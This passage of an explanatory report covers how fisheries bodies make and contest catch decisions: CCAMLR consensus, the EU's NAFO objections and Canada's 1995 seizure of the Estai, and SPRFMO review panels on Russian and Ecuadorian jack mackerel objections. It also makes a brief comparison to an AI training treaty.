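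The krill trigger was easy to accept, however. Members set it above what the fleet was then catching, and even the record catch of 2024 had reached only about 80 per cent of it when they met that October. For decades, members gave up very little by accepting the limit. Reaching it also closes the fishery only until the next season opens.

### Is consensus worth the price?

The main argument for consensus is that governments are more likely to carry out rules they have accepted. Schatz reports this view but adds that the rules are often less ambitious. A modest rule that binds everyone can be as good as a strict one with exemptions. In the invented body, the lawful catch after the two objections was 63,200 tonnes. If all five members had agreed to that limit from the start, the stock would have been no worse off, and the three cooperative members would not have carried the whole cut.

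CCAMLR's record gives this argument some support. *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR* points to badly depleted toothfish and icefish stocks that have recovered enough for controlled fishing in some areas. In 2016, the members agreed on a large protected area in the Ross Sea despite serious political differences. When the krill fishery reached its limit in 2025, China, which wanted higher catches, reported that every vessel had complied with the measure. This doesn't prove that voting would have done worse. Schatz warns that there are no in-depth studies of how decision rules affect results, and much depends on which states are members.

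Critics reply that consensus reduces a measure to what the least willing member will accept and lets one member preserve the status quo. CCAMLR promised a network of protected areas in 2009, and seventeen years later it has two such areas, as Heath (2026) noted in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. A member can also withhold agreement on one subject to gain something on another, as the United Kingdom accused Russia of doing in 2019. The South Georgia case also weakens the compliance argument, because the refusal left no agreed catch limit to comply with.

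Some bodies, such as the South Pacific one, try to keep the benefits of consensus without the veto by voting only when consensus fails. CCAMLR could not easily make this change, because any member can veto a proposal to limit the veto. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* made this point about a suggestion that members accused of breaking the rules lose their veto in those cases. In 2025 the European Union offered to pay for an independent assessment of CCAMLR's performance, but by its account one member blocked even this.

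Governments can still apply pressure from outside. Dialogue Earth suggested that countries that buy large amounts of fish could threaten sanctions against a state that shields its vessels. It said the European Union had used this approach to make South Korea change its policy on distant-water fishing.

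## What happened when the European Union objected to quotas in the Northwest Atlantic?

NAFO's members vote when they cannot agree, so a government can be outvoted on its quota and then object to it. The European Union, then called the European Community, did this many times after 1985. When it objected to its share of Greenland halibut in 1995, Canada seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas.

### The objections of 1985 to 1991

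About a tenth of the Grand Bank, the shallow fishing ground off Newfoundland, lies outside Canada's 200-mile zone. NAFO regulates fishing in these outer waters, known as the Nose and the Tail of the Bank. Cod and flatfish live on both sides of the line, so overfishing outside it also depletes the stocks inside, as Canada (1996) argued in a written pleading to the International Court of Justice.

Spain and Portugal brought large distant-water fleets when they joined the Community in 1986. These fleets received few fishing opportunities in Community waters, and other coastal states were expelling them from new 200-mile zones (Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag, *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic*). Many of the boats moved to the Northwest Atlantic, where the Community's NAFO quotas were far too small for them.

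Franckx and his co-authors report 48 Community objections between 1985 and 1991. They took the figure from Canada's pleading in a lawsuit with Spain, but Spain could easily have exposed a false count because members lodge objections formally with NAFO. Many of the 48 were probably repeats, since a member has to object again to each year's quotas and NAFO's quota table for 1995 had only eleven stocks.

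Figures for American plaice, a flatfish, show how far catches could exceed quotas. Canada's delegate gave them at a meeting in Brussels, according to NAFO's *Report of the Special Meeting of the Fisheries Commission* (1995).

| Year | Community's NAFO quota for plaice (tonnes) | Catch the Community reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 700 | 21,161 |
| 1987 | 610 | 17,014 |

The reported catch was about 30 times the quota in the first year and 28 times in the second. The excess in 1986 alone equalled 37 per cent of NAFO's total limit of 55,000 tonnes for plaice on the Grand Bank. Even a catch of this size did not breach the quota, because a member that objected in time was not bound by it.

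NAFO then cut its total catch limits year after year. By 1994 the limit had fallen from 55,000 tonnes to zero for Grand Bank plaice, and from 33,000 tonnes to zero for cod on the southern part of the bank. In 1995 boats were not allowed to target six of the eleven stocks in the quota table.

### Did the objections cause the collapses?

Many Canadians blamed the objections for the fishing moratoria that followed. In a parliamentary debate published by openparliament.ca, the member for St. John's West said that the objections of the late 1980s had led to the moratoria on cod and flatfish on the Tail of the Bank. Canada argued more broadly in its pleading that excessive use of the objection procedure had prevented NAFO from regulating the fisheries effectively.

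The plaice catches are good evidence for the narrower charge, because a total allowable catch cannot protect a stock if one member takes more than a third of that total on top of everyone else's quotas.

But evidence in the same pleading weakens the broader charge. By 1996 Canada had ten moratoria in force on groundfish, the species that live near the seabed, covering most of the commercially important stocks that lay wholly inside its own zone. Those stocks had collapsed too, even though Canada set their catch limits itself and no objection at NAFO gave foreign fleets access to them.

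Canada also had much larger quotas than the Community. Its delegate told the Brussels meeting that Canadian quotas under NAFO had been 99,185 tonnes in 1986, compared with about 24,000 for the Community. By 1995 Canada's quotas had fallen to 6,699 tonnes, and more than 40,000 Canadians had lost their usual work. These losses explain much of the anger in Newfoundland, but they also show how much of the fishing had been Canadian.

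Changes in the sea probably contributed, along with fishing. The same delegate, arguing for a larger Canadian quota, reported that scientists had seen Greenland halibut decline in the 1980s by more than fishing could explain, and had suggested that the fish were moving into deeper water. He said cod and plaice were making similar moves.

Some of the overfishing had nothing to do with the right to object. Canadian inspectors had found many violations on Community boats, and the small fish in their catches suggested that they used nets with illegally small mesh. Franckx and his co-authors add that Spanish and Portuguese vessels misreported catches in 1993 and 1994 and apparently faced little punishment at home. Other boats sailed under the flags of states such as Panama and Belize, which were not NAFO members and so were not bound by its quotas. NAFO was also still closing fisheries long after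 1991, and dates its moratorium on redfish on the eastern Grand Bank to 1998.

Objections therefore probably did real damage to plaice, and perhaps to cod, on the Tail of the Bank, but they cannot explain a collapse that extended across Canada's waters.

NAFO had no limit for Greenland halibut before 1995, so objections played no part in the stock's decline before then. A Canadian opposition speech, also on openparliament.ca, cited scientific papers that put the stock at about 225,000 tonnes in 1984 and 37,000 in 1992. Spanish boats caught only 13 tonnes in 1989 but more than 40,000 in 1994, so the decline began before they arrived in large numbers, and they made it worse. Canada's early limits were not cautious either. In 1989 it set its own limit for the stock at 100,000 tonnes, although its boats had caught only about 19,000 tonnes in 1984.

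### The forced vote on Greenland halibut

In September 1994 NAFO set its first total allowable catch for Greenland halibut, which Canadians call turbot, at 27,000 tonnes for 1995. The limit covered Canadian waters as well as the high seas. Justo's *The beginning of the end*, an account from the Spanish fishing port of Vigo, says that scientists had recommended 40,000 tonnes and that Canada pushed for less. The EU opposed the 27,000-tonne limit at the meeting but passed legislation to enforce it.

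The members still had to divide the total. They met in Brussels from 30 January to 1 February 1995, and the EU and Canada each proposed a formula that favoured its own fleet. The EU wanted to use recent catches, from 1991 to 1993, which would have given it three-quarters of the fish. It argued that its boats had developed the deep-water fishery and that every fleet should accept similar cuts. Canada wanted to use older catches, most of which came from inside its zone. It said the recent catches should not count because the EU had taken them against scientific advice. The EU's formula would have given a larger share to a state that fished heavily just before a limit took effect.

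The proposals, in the order in which delegates made them, were as follows.

| Proposal | Canada (%) | EU (%) | All others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba's first | 65 | 24 | 11 |
| EU's first | 13 | 76 | 11 |
| Canada's | 62 | 13 | 25 |
| EU's second | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Cuba's second | 60 | 13 | 27 |

Canada had opened by claiming 75 per cent, so it could present Cuba's second proposal as a concession. But most of the fish for other members came from cutting the EU's share to about half of what Cuba had first suggested. Russia and Japan received their own quotas under the second proposal, and both voted for it.

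The EU asked the chairman not to hold a vote. Its delegate warned that Canada would probably win it and would be responsible for the consequences. The chairman explained that without a decision there would be an "olympic fishery", in which everyone could fish until the catch reached 27,000 tonnes. Canada rejected this as unfair to every member except the EU. Canadian boats did not start fishing for halibut until summer, while EU trawlers were already at work.

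Canada insisted on a vote. Four delegations opposed holding one, Poland took no position and the others remained silent, so the chairman concluded that a majority favoured voting. Cuba's second proposal then passed by six votes to five, with two abstentions. It would have failed under NAFO's present two-thirds rule. Japan said it had voted partly out of compassion for Canadian fishing towns, and that its vote applied only to 1995. The EU's delegate immediately said that he did not rule out an objection.

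Even some Canadians thought their government had gone too far. The opposition member who cited the decline of the stock also complained that Canada had increased its share of the turbot from about 10 per cent to 60, while the EU's had fallen from about 75 per cent to 12.5. He quoted a Canadian fisheries scientist who said the shift was too radical for some fishing nations to accept willingly. He questioned whether anyone should have been catching turbot that year, since few of the fish in recent catches were old enough to breed.

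### 42,230 tonnes under a limit of 27,000

The EU objected to the allocation but accepted the total. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 850/95* (1995), adopted on 6 April, set the EU's own quota for its boats at 18,630 tonnes. This was exactly the 69 per cent of the total that the EU had last asked for in Brussels. The middle column below comes from NAFO's *Quota Table for 1995* (1995).

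| Member | NAFO's allocation (tonnes) | With the EU's own quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 16,300 | 16,300 |
| EU | 3,400 | 18,630 |
| Russia | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Japan | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Others | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 27,000 | 42,230 |

The quotas now added up to 15,230 tonnes more than the total allowable catch, an excess of 56 per cent.

The EU did not plan for the fleets to catch all of this. Its regulation provided for stopping the EU fishery once all members together had caught 27,000 tonnes, even if EU boats had not used up their own quota. The objection therefore did not threaten the stock on paper, but it would have started a race that EU boats were well placed to win. If they had caught their 18,630 tonnes first, only 8,370 would have remained for members to which NAFO had allotted 23,600. Those members would have had to give up most of their quotas or exceed the 27,000-tonne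 limit.

The governments were therefore arguing over how to divide the catch. A treaty that allowed each country a certain amount of AI training would also have shares to divide, but one that stopped training completely would not.

EU boats would soon have exceeded their quota of 3,400 tonnes. The EU expected its catch to reach 1,673 tonnes by 30 January, while Canada estimated 3,000 to 3,200. If Canada was right, the fleet had caught nearly all its quota for the year before the members voted on that quota.

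### The seizure of the Estai

Canada had prepared for a confrontation a year earlier, in May 1994, when its parliament amended the Coastal Fisheries Protection Act. The amendment let Canadian officers board and arrest foreign fishing vessels on the high seas in NAFO's area, and use force to disable a ship if necessary. The first regulations applied to vessels without a nationality and to those of six states, including Panama and Belize, that registered many foreign-owned ships.

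On 3 March 1995, after the EU had objected, Canada amended its regulations to prohibit Spanish and Portuguese vessels from fishing for Greenland halibut on the high seas off Newfoundland. This was stricter than NAFO's decision, which had given the EU 3,400 tonnes.

On 9 March Canadian officers boarded the Spanish trawler Estai outside the 200-mile line, after a chase in which they fired warning shots. They arrested the master and took the ship to St. John's. The master was free on bail of C$8,000 three days later, and the owners recovered the ship on 15 March after posting a bond of C$500,000. Justo reports that 100,000 people demonstrated in Vigo, and that Canadian patrols later cut other trawlers' net cables.

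According to NAFO's quota table, the halibut shares took effect on 12 May, two months after Canada arrested the Estai. At the time of the arrest, Canada was enforcing its own law, and no NAFO halibut quota bound the EU, whether or not it had objected.

The seizure also weakened inspection. NAFO's members allowed one another's officers to board their vessels, and the opposition member said Canadians had inspected the Estai eleven times since January 1994. He argued that they should have found any illegal gear then, and that Canada had now lost its ability to inspect the Spanish fleet.

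### The settlement

Canada and the EU reached a deal within six weeks and signed it on 20 April 1995. The *Agreed Minute* (European Community and Canada, 1995) kept the total of 27,000 tonnes but replaced the shares that NAFO had adopted.

Canada promised to catch no more than 10,000 tonnes in 1995, down from its NAFO quota of 16,300. The EU agreed to limit its catch from 16 April onwards to 5,013 tonnes. That was more than its NAFO quota for the whole year, and it didn't include what EU boats had caught since January. On 30 October, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2565/95* (1995) closed the fishery to EU vessels because they had used up the new quota.

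The two sides also agreed to ask NAFO to divide the stock geographically. Canada would get the 7,000 tonnes assigned to its northern waters, and the other 20,000 would go to the southern area, where the EU fished. From 1996, the EU and Canada would split their share of the southern total ten to three.

Much of the rest concerned enforcement. Both sides agreed to put an independent observer on every vessel in NAFO's area and satellite trackers on 35 per cent of them. If an inspector found a serious violation, the ship's own government would have to send an officer within 48 hours. Canada offered to pay for observers on other members' boats, except for their room and board.

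Canada agreed to remove Spain and Portugal from its regulation, and the EU insisted that Canada drop the prosecution and return the bond, bail and catch. Neither side admitted it was wrong about the law. The EU could treat any new Canadian rule against its vessels on the high seas as a breach of the deal, and Canada could also claim a breach if the EU persistently failed to control its fleet.

NAFO's other members had taken no part in these talks, but they accepted most of the result. NAFO's *Report of the Fisheries Commission, Special Meeting* (1995), the minutes of a June meeting in Toronto, records that they unanimously approved the geographical split for 1995 and prepared the inspection rules for adoption in September. Estonia, Latvia and Cuba were worried about the cost of observers or satellite equipment, and the members put off a proposal for more inspectors at sea until 1997.

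The settlement did not restrict the right to object, which stayed in its old form until 2017.

### What the courts decided

Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice on 28 March 1995 and continued the case after the settlement. It argued that only Spain had authority over a Spanish ship on the high seas. The court never ruled on this argument.

States can choose in advance whether to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and may exclude certain kinds of dispute when they do. Canada had accepted it in 1985, but replaced that acceptance with a new one on 10 May 1994, the day the government introduced its fisheries bill. The court's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998) reproduces the new text, which excluded disputes over Canadian conservation measures for vessels in NAFO's area "and the enforcement of such measures". Canada's foreign minister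 said openly that the purpose was to protect the new law.

Spain replied that Canada's actions could not count as conservation measures if they violated international law. The judges disagreed, holding that the measures' lawfulness was a separate question, which they could consider only if they had jurisdiction. On 4 December 1998 they decided by twelve votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, according to the press release for the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998).

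Canada, which complained that the EU could lawfully opt out of a quota, had thus lawfully opted out of the jurisdiction of the court that might have judged its response.

The owners and master of the Estai also sued in Canada. The trial judge found that Canada had the legal right to make the arrest, and saw no basis for concluding that the regulation had a purpose other than conservation, according to the CML CMI Database. He still awarded some damages, which an appeal court cancelled in 2007. The judges applied Canadian law, so their decisions did not settle the international dispute. In *¿Un Acto de Pirateria?*, a Canadian thesis on the affair, Revel (1996) considered the arrest illegal under international law but a predictable step for Canada.

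Twenty-eight Spanish shipowners, including the company that owned the Estai, sought compensation from the EU for accepting both the total catch limit of 27,000 tonnes and the quota of 5,013 tonnes. The Court of First Instance rejected their claim in *Area Cova, SA and Others v Council of the European Union* (2001). It held that fishing companies had no right to expect a quota to stay the same, especially when governments had to negotiate it with other states.

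### What each side gained

Revel concluded that both sides got what they wanted, and that Canada, though smaller, achieved more than the EU because its position was more coherent. The EU was certainly divided. Justo reports that Britain and Ireland openly supported Canada.

Revel's judgement is convincing. Canada had complained for years about fine-mesh nets and false catch reports, and within six weeks of the seizure it had secured a promise of observers on every EU vessel.

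The EU did better on quotas. NAFO's *Quota Table for 1996* gave it 11,070 of the 20,000 tonnes in the southern area, more than three times its original allocation for 1995. Canada received 3,000 there. If the northern 7,000 tonnes are counted as Canada's, the EU had 41 per cent of the earlier 27,000-tonne total and Canada had 37 per cent. The EU's share was almost exactly halfway between the 69 per cent it had claimed and the just under 13 per cent NAFO had given it.

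The EU's objection was probably one reason it won a larger share. If the six-to-five vote had bound the EU, Canada would have had little reason to give up 6,300 tonnes in 1995. But the EU might have won a larger share later without objecting, since Japan wanted the members to reconsider the division in September. The effects of the objection are also hard to separate from those of the seizure because the two happened so close together.

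The deal still meant a severe cut for the crews. The EU had caught about 48,000 tonnes of Greenland halibut in 1993, according to Revel, so the quota for 1996 was less than a quarter of that. Boat owners in Galicia, the region around Vigo, expected to lose up to 18 billion pesetas in revenue. Most of this loss came from the total of 27,000 tonnes, which the EU had already accepted. Even the quota of 18,630 tonnes that the EU had set for itself would have meant catching about 60 per cent less than in 1993.

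The stock was probably better off under the settlement than under the competing quotas, because the two largest fleets now had limits they accepted and observers to check compliance. But after NAFO's vote failed to produce an allocation that both sides accepted, it took an arrest at sea and a bilateral deal to reach one.

### The shrimp objection

A later dispute over shrimp was less dramatic but harder to settle. Denmark, which represents the Faroe Islands and Greenland in NAFO, objected to how members had divided the total allowable catch of shrimp on the northern Grand Bank. In NAFO's *Amendment to time restrictions for 3L shrimp fishery* (2006), a proposal on fishing seasons, Denmark maintained its objection and called the division a temporary measure rather than a proper allocation.

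According to a Canadian official's testimony on openparliament.ca, the Faroe Islands and Greenland set their own quota, which would push the combined catch above NAFO's total. Canada closed its ports to their boats. It later reopened them so that the two sides could negotiate in good faith, but the talks did not resolve the disagreement between the Faroes and the other members.

The official said only one other objection was still unresolved. Iceland had objected to NAFO's rules for shrimp on the Flemish Cap, where members limited the number of fishing days instead of setting a total catch and quotas. NAFO still uses fishing days for that stock, but it has allotted none to Canada, the Faroe Islands or Greenland for 2026.

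## What did independent panels decide when Russia and Ecuador objected to jack mackerel quotas?

In 1995 no independent body judged whether the EU was right to object to its halibut quota. The convention that created the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), negotiated between 2006 and 2009, keeps the right to object but requires a panel to review every objection. Between 2013 and 2023, panels reviewed three objections, all to quotas for Chilean jack mackerel. They upheld two complaints of discrimination but never accepted the objector's own quota unchanged.

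### The collapse of the stock

Jack mackerel live off Chile, Peru and Ecuador and far out on the high seas. Catches grew through the 1980s and peaked at five million tonnes in 1995, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013). They fell for four years, held steady until 2007 and then fell again. Scientists advised in 2009 that fishing had probably exceeded sustainable levels since at least 2002.

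Between early 2006 and the end of 2010, the total weight of the stock fell by an estimated 65 per cent, to 11 per cent of its unfished level. The spawning stock (fish old enough to breed) was down to 3 per cent. The chair of the talks to set up the new body said this was quite possibly the most depleted major stock under any regional fisheries body.

The convention was not yet in force, so the governments could only make voluntary promises. In 2009 they agreed to hold their catches to the levels of 2007, 2008 or 2009. In 2011 they agreed to limit that year's catches to 60 per cent of 2010 levels, and agreed in principle to limit catches in 2012 to 40 per cent of 2010 levels.

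Cuba, the Faroe Islands, South Korea and Venezuela would not accept the 2011 cut. China said it would reduce its catch by 30 per cent instead of 40. A year later the stock had not improved significantly, and the participants unanimously confirmed the deeper cut for 2012.

### How the convention limits the right to object

The South Pacific commission generally decides by consensus. Under Article 16, its chair can call a vote after concluding that the members have exhausted all efforts to agree. A catch limit then needs three-quarters of the votes. Article 17 gives a member 60 days from notification to object.

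The objector must explain its grounds in detail. It must also adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect" to the one it rejects and starts on the same date. In the Indian Ocean or the Northeast Atlantic, a member can object without doing either.

The convention allows a member to object on only two grounds. The member can argue that a measure unjustifiably discriminates against it "in form or in fact", which covers both open discrimination and a neutral rule with a discriminatory result. It can also argue that the measure conflicts with the convention itself, with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea or with the Fish Stocks Agreement.

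An objection automatically leads to a review by a three-member panel. The objector appoints one panellist, the commission's chair appoints another, and the two sides agree on a third, who presides. If two members object on the same grounds, one panel of five hears both objections. Other members can submit arguments, and the panel must report within 45 days. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that supports international arbitrations, has provided the administrative staff.

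The consequences depend on what the panel finds.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The measure discriminates, and the alternative is equivalent | The objector follows its alternative |
| The measure discriminates, and the alternative would be equivalent with changes | The panel recommends the changes |
| The measure discriminates, and the alternative is not equivalent | The panel can recommend a different alternative |
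| The measure conflicts with the convention or other relevant law | The members hold an extraordinary meeting |
| Neither ground is justified | The panel must still decide whether the alternative is equivalent |

Under the older procedures, an objector stays exempt until it chooses to withdraw its objection. In the South Pacific, Article 17 exempts an objector from the measure "except in accordance with" the rules on review, so a member that loses its case can also lose its exemption.

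### 2013: no quota for Russia

At its first meeting, the commission adopted a 2013 catch limit of 360,000 tonnes for the high seas and, with Chile's consent, Chilean waters. The members also agreed that catches across the stock's whole range, including Peruvian and Ecuadorian waters, should not exceed 438,000 tonnes.

The members divided the 360,000 tonnes in proportion to the catch each had reported for 2010. The other members with quotas then gave Chile a tenth of theirs for that year, which brought Chile's quota to 249,796 tonnes, or 69 per cent of the total. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for 2010 but received nothing, because that figure depended on a single ship.

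#### The Lafayette

The Lafayette, which Russia described as a trawler, was the only vessel Russia had authorised to fish for jack mackerel in the area in 2010. When French officials inspected it in Tahiti in January 2010, the captain told them he was master of a fishing vessel, but they found no fishing gear on board. They later concluded that it was a former oil tanker converted to process fish. Spanish officials inspected it in December 2011, and the EU reported that it was also highly unlikely to have worked as a pair trawler, which tows a net together with another vessel.

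Peru's records showed that four Peruvian boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to the Lafayette in 2010, about three-quarters of the catch Russia reported. Peru had reported a catch of 40,516 tonnes, so including both countries' catches in full would probably have counted many of the same fish twice.

Russia replied that its shipping register had certified the vessel for fishing. At the hearing, its representative said that under Russian law the quota belongs to a vessel, and others may be paid to help fill it. He acknowledged that Russia's reporting rules for the high seas had been fairly lax in 2010, and said Russia now collected about ten times as much information.

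The secretariat had left the Russian figure out of its data, pending proper fishing records. As a result, Russia's share came to zero when the members chose 2010 as the year for calculating shares.

#### Russia's own limit

Russia objected on 19 April and set itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes. It had added its 41,315 tonnes to the other members' catches for 2010 and worked out that its part was 5.54 per cent:

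0.0554 × 360,000 = 19,944 tonnes

If the other members had kept their quotas, the total would have been 379,944 tonnes. Russia promised that its boats would stop fishing once all members together had caught 360,000 tonnes, even if it had not filled its own quota. The EU had made a similar promise in 1995, when it set its own halibut quota.

Russia argued that other states had kept their quotas despite also submitting incomplete data. It said the commission should have considered Russia's earlier catches and scientific work, which are among the ten criteria for dividing a catch under Article 21 of the convention. New Zealand, Chile and the EU answered that the Russian data were unreliable. The commission's chair added that the members had not attempted a full division under Article 21, since they needed a quick, temporary way to cut catches and negotiating permanent shares at a first meeting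 wasn't feasible.

#### The ruling

The panel gave its findings on 5 July 2013. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings* (2013) described the case as the first of its kind under the convention. The panel accepted that the total catch limit was urgent and that nobody had planned to exclude Russia. Russia's quota came to zero because two decisions combined, one to use 2010 as the reference year and another to disregard the Lafayette's catch.

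The panel still found unjustifiable discrimination. Russia had fished for jack mackerel for years and had taken part in all the negotiations. The same measure had also given it an allowance for the size of its fleet. Nobody had convincingly justified leaving Russia with no quota, or the windfall to the other members, some of which might have entered the fishery only after negotiations on the convention began.

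New Zealand argued that any quota for Russia would have to raise the total or reduce another member's quota, so it could never be equivalent to the original measure. The panel rejected this argument because the convention also allows members to object to decisions on shares. But it also rejected Russia's proposed quota of 19,944 tonnes. Russia's promise to stop fishing when the total catch reached 360,000 tonnes largely protected the total, but it didn't protect the other members, who had planned their seasons around their quotas. Chile said it was days away from using up its own quota, so any fish Russia took would probably have reduced what the fleets still fishing could catch.

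The panel recommended that Russia authorise fishing only once it had concluded from the organisation's catch reports that the members were unlikely to catch 360,000 tonnes. Russian boats would have to stop if the total catch reached that amount. This gave Russia lower priority than every other member, whereas its own plan would have let it compete with them for the remaining fish.

One panellist, Valeria Carvajal, wrote a separate opinion, which SPRFMO's *2013 Objection by the Russian Federation* lists beside the findings. During the case, she was concerned about where Russia's quota would come from. In *Questions by Ms. Valeria Carvajal*, she asked Russia whether it wanted to reduce the other members' catches or raise the total.

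SPRFMO announced on 7 August that Russia had accepted the panel's recommendation. The reported catch for the year was 353,123 tonnes, which left 6,877 tonnes of the limit unused. The unused amount was about a third of what Russia had claimed.

The panel's decision was sensible on the evidence. Doubts about the Lafayette were a good reason to refuse Russia 19,944 tonnes, but not to give it zero. By withholding a fixed quota, the panel also avoided rewarding Russia for a catch figure that nobody could verify. Russia gained more later, when the commission gave it 13,445 tonnes for 2014. No member objected to the jack mackerel measure between then and 2017.

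### 2018: Ecuador asks for enough fish for one boat

Ecuador first received a quota in 2015, although it had no history of catching jack mackerel on the high seas. The quota was 1,100 tonnes, and Ecuador transferred all of it to Chile every year, as the rules allow. Ecuador said it wanted to build its own high-seas fishery but needed at least 6,500 tonnes to run a single vessel profitably.

In January 2017 the members agreed on percentage shares that would apply from 2018 to 2021. Ecuador missed that meeting because it was dealing with the effects of the 2016 earthquake. It asked for 5,690 tonnes in a letter that arrived two days before the meeting ended, but the members did not grant the request. At the same meeting, Peru and South Korea negotiated increases larger than their proportional shares. Ecuador received 0.2391 per cent of the stock-wide limit.

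The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) describes what happened next. Ecuador asked for 6,500 tonnes at the 2018 meeting, without having submitted a formal proposal beforehand. The commission applied the agreed percentage instead:

0.002391 × 576,000 = 1,377 tonnes

Thirteen members voted for the measure, Ecuador voted against it and the Cook Islands were absent. Ecuador objected on 28 March, nearly four weeks after transferring its whole quota for the year to Chile.

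#### Why the objection failed

Peru and Chile tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that Ecuador was really objecting to the percentages set in 2017, when the deadline for doing so had long passed, and that it had accepted the 2018 measure by transferring its quota. The panel rejected both arguments. A commission can amend a multi-year agreement at any time, so its refusal to amend this one in 2018 was a new decision that Ecuador could object to.

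Ecuador then argued that the members had divided the fish by past catches alone and ignored the interests of developing coastal states. The panel agreed that a division based on only one of the convention's criteria could be unlawful. But Ecuador had received a quota without any past catch on the high seas, so the members must have considered something else. The convention lists ten criteria without ranking them. The panel concluded that this gives the commission wide discretion, and that an objector needs compelling evidence that the commission exceeded it.

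The panel rejected Ecuador's discrimination complaint for similar reasons. The members had considered Ecuador's requests even though both arrived late. Many of the other states with quotas were also developing countries, and only three years had passed since Ecuador received its first quota. But the panel left open the possibility that failing to increase a small quota for much longer could become discriminatory.

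Ecuador claimed that its quota would take about 25 years to reach 6,500 tonnes if the stock-wide limit kept growing by 17 per cent a year. This is correct only if the quota rises by a fixed 200 tonnes or so each year. With compound growth of 17 per cent, it would take about ten years.

#### The fish that Ecuador called a reserve

For 2018, the commission had set a catch limit of 576,000 tonnes for the whole stock and one of 517,582 tonnes for the high seas and Chilean waters. Ecuador called the difference of 58,418 tonnes a reserve and proposed to take the extra 5,123 tonnes from it, arguing that this would not harm the stock or reduce anyone's quota.

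The panel explained that the members had set these fish aside for catches in the waters of Peru and Ecuador, where neither government had agreed to apply the commission's measure. The measure's wording reflected this. It said that members "shall" keep to the smaller limit, but that catches across the whole stock only "should" stay below the larger one.

Moving fish from the set-aside to the high seas would therefore have raised the binding limit without a binding reduction elsewhere. If Peru had kept fishing as before, the total catch would have grown. The panel concluded that Ecuador's alternative was not equivalent, so the objection failed on both grounds and on this test.

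But Ecuador soon got a larger quota in another way. In 2020 it agreed to apply the measure in its own waters, and its share rose to 1.2638 per cent. The other members' percentages did not change, so the additional share came out of the set-aside after all, but catches in Ecuador's waters now counted against a binding limit. By 2022 its quota was 11,374 tonnes, but it transferred almost all of this to other members and caught only 5 tonnes, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023). The economics of running a single boat on a small quota may therefore not have been the only obstacle to an Ecuadorian fishery.

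### 2023: ten-year shares after five days of talks

By 2022 most of the jack mackerel catch came from Chilean waters. Other members transferred unused quotas to Chile, which raised its limit that year from 581,074 tonnes to 731,292. Chile caught nearly all of that amount and asked for a larger permanent share. Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama wanted quotas for the first time.

The commission met in Ecuador from 13 to 17 February 2023. A working group discussed the shares, and the chair used its talks to propose a compromise to the members. Chile's share would rise from 64.56 to 66.37 per cent, and the three newcomers would each receive 1,100 tonnes. Every other member's share would fall by about 7.9 per cent of its previous size. The new shares would last for ten years.

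The stock was growing, so no member's quota would fall in tonnes. Russia's share dropped from 3.2825 to 3.0230 per cent, but its quota rose from 29,543 tonnes to 32,649. Russia wanted any increase for Chile and the newcomers to come only from members that volunteered to give up part of their shares. Many other members thought this unfair, because it would give every state a reason to keep its own share and wait for others to give up theirs.

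The measure needed twelve votes and passed by thirteen to three, with China, Peru and Russia against. Only six members had made significant catches in recent years, and half of them opposed it. The other ten voting members all supported it, although they had no quota or generally transferred theirs.

#### Two objections become one

Russia objected on 10 April and China on 20 April. Both complained about their shares, so a five-member panel formed to hear the two cases together. China withdrew its objection on 2 June, before the hearing, and the panel continued with three members.

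Russia applied its old percentage to the new stock-wide limit of 1,080,000 tonnes, which gave it 35,452 tonnes. The dispute was over 2,803 tonnes.

Russia's main complaint was that the commission had rewarded Chile for catching other members' transferred quotas. Earlier measures had stated that transfers would not affect later agreements on shares. Peru supported Russia on this point. The EU replied that transfers could not have been the only basis for the decision, since the newcomers had never received any. The panel added that a clause in one year's measure could not cancel the commission's duty under the convention to consider past catches. It also thought that Chile's large catches in its own waters might just show where the fish were.

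Russia also claimed that the members needed its consent to reduce its share. The panel found no support for this in the convention. If every state had to consent to a cut in its own share, the members could hardly ever change the shares or admit a newcomer.

#### Discrimination by haste

The panel did not find enough evidence of discrimination. The same percentage cut had applied to Russia and to members that did not fish. Treating different cases alike can be discriminatory, but the commission had not explained why it chose a single percentage, so the panel had little to assess.

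The panel found discrimination in the procedure instead. The members had spent only five days negotiating shares meant to last ten years, and the panel knew of no preparatory talks about them. The previous multi-year agreement had covered only four years. The panel thought the members had paid too little attention to the ideas and proposals of Russia and similar fishing states, partly because they were in a hurry.

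This finding is open to dispute because every member had the same five days, and the chair had announced a working group months in advance. Russia had presented its approach there, and the working group's chair had asked the others to consider it. The finding makes more sense given that members with few or no boats in the fishery had outvoted half of those that fished, although the convention gives each member one vote whether it fishes or not.

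#### How the panel calculated 33,974 tonnes

The panel then needed a quota for Russia that respected both the total limit and the other members' expectations. Russia's 35,452 tonnes was 20 per cent more than its 2022 quota, matching the increase in the stock-wide limit. The panel considered this too risky.

It used 15 per cent instead. The commission's instructions to its scientists normally allow the stock-wide limit to change by no more than 15 per cent from one year to the next. The scientists had recommended a rise of that size for 2023, but the members had made a one-year exception and agreed on 20 per cent. Russia had mentioned the 15 per cent rule in its own submission. The calculation was:

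29,543 × 1.15 = 33,974 tonnes

| Basis for Russia's 2023 quota | Increase over 2022 | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| The commission's measure | 10.5% | 32,649 |
| The panel's recommendation | 15% | 33,974 |
| Russia's objection | 20% | 35,452 |

The panel's figure gave Russia 1,325 tonnes more than the commission had, or about 47 per cent of the increase Russia sought. With this change, the panel found Russia's alternative equivalent to the commission's measure. It also found that the rest of the commission's measure still bound Russia, including the total limits.

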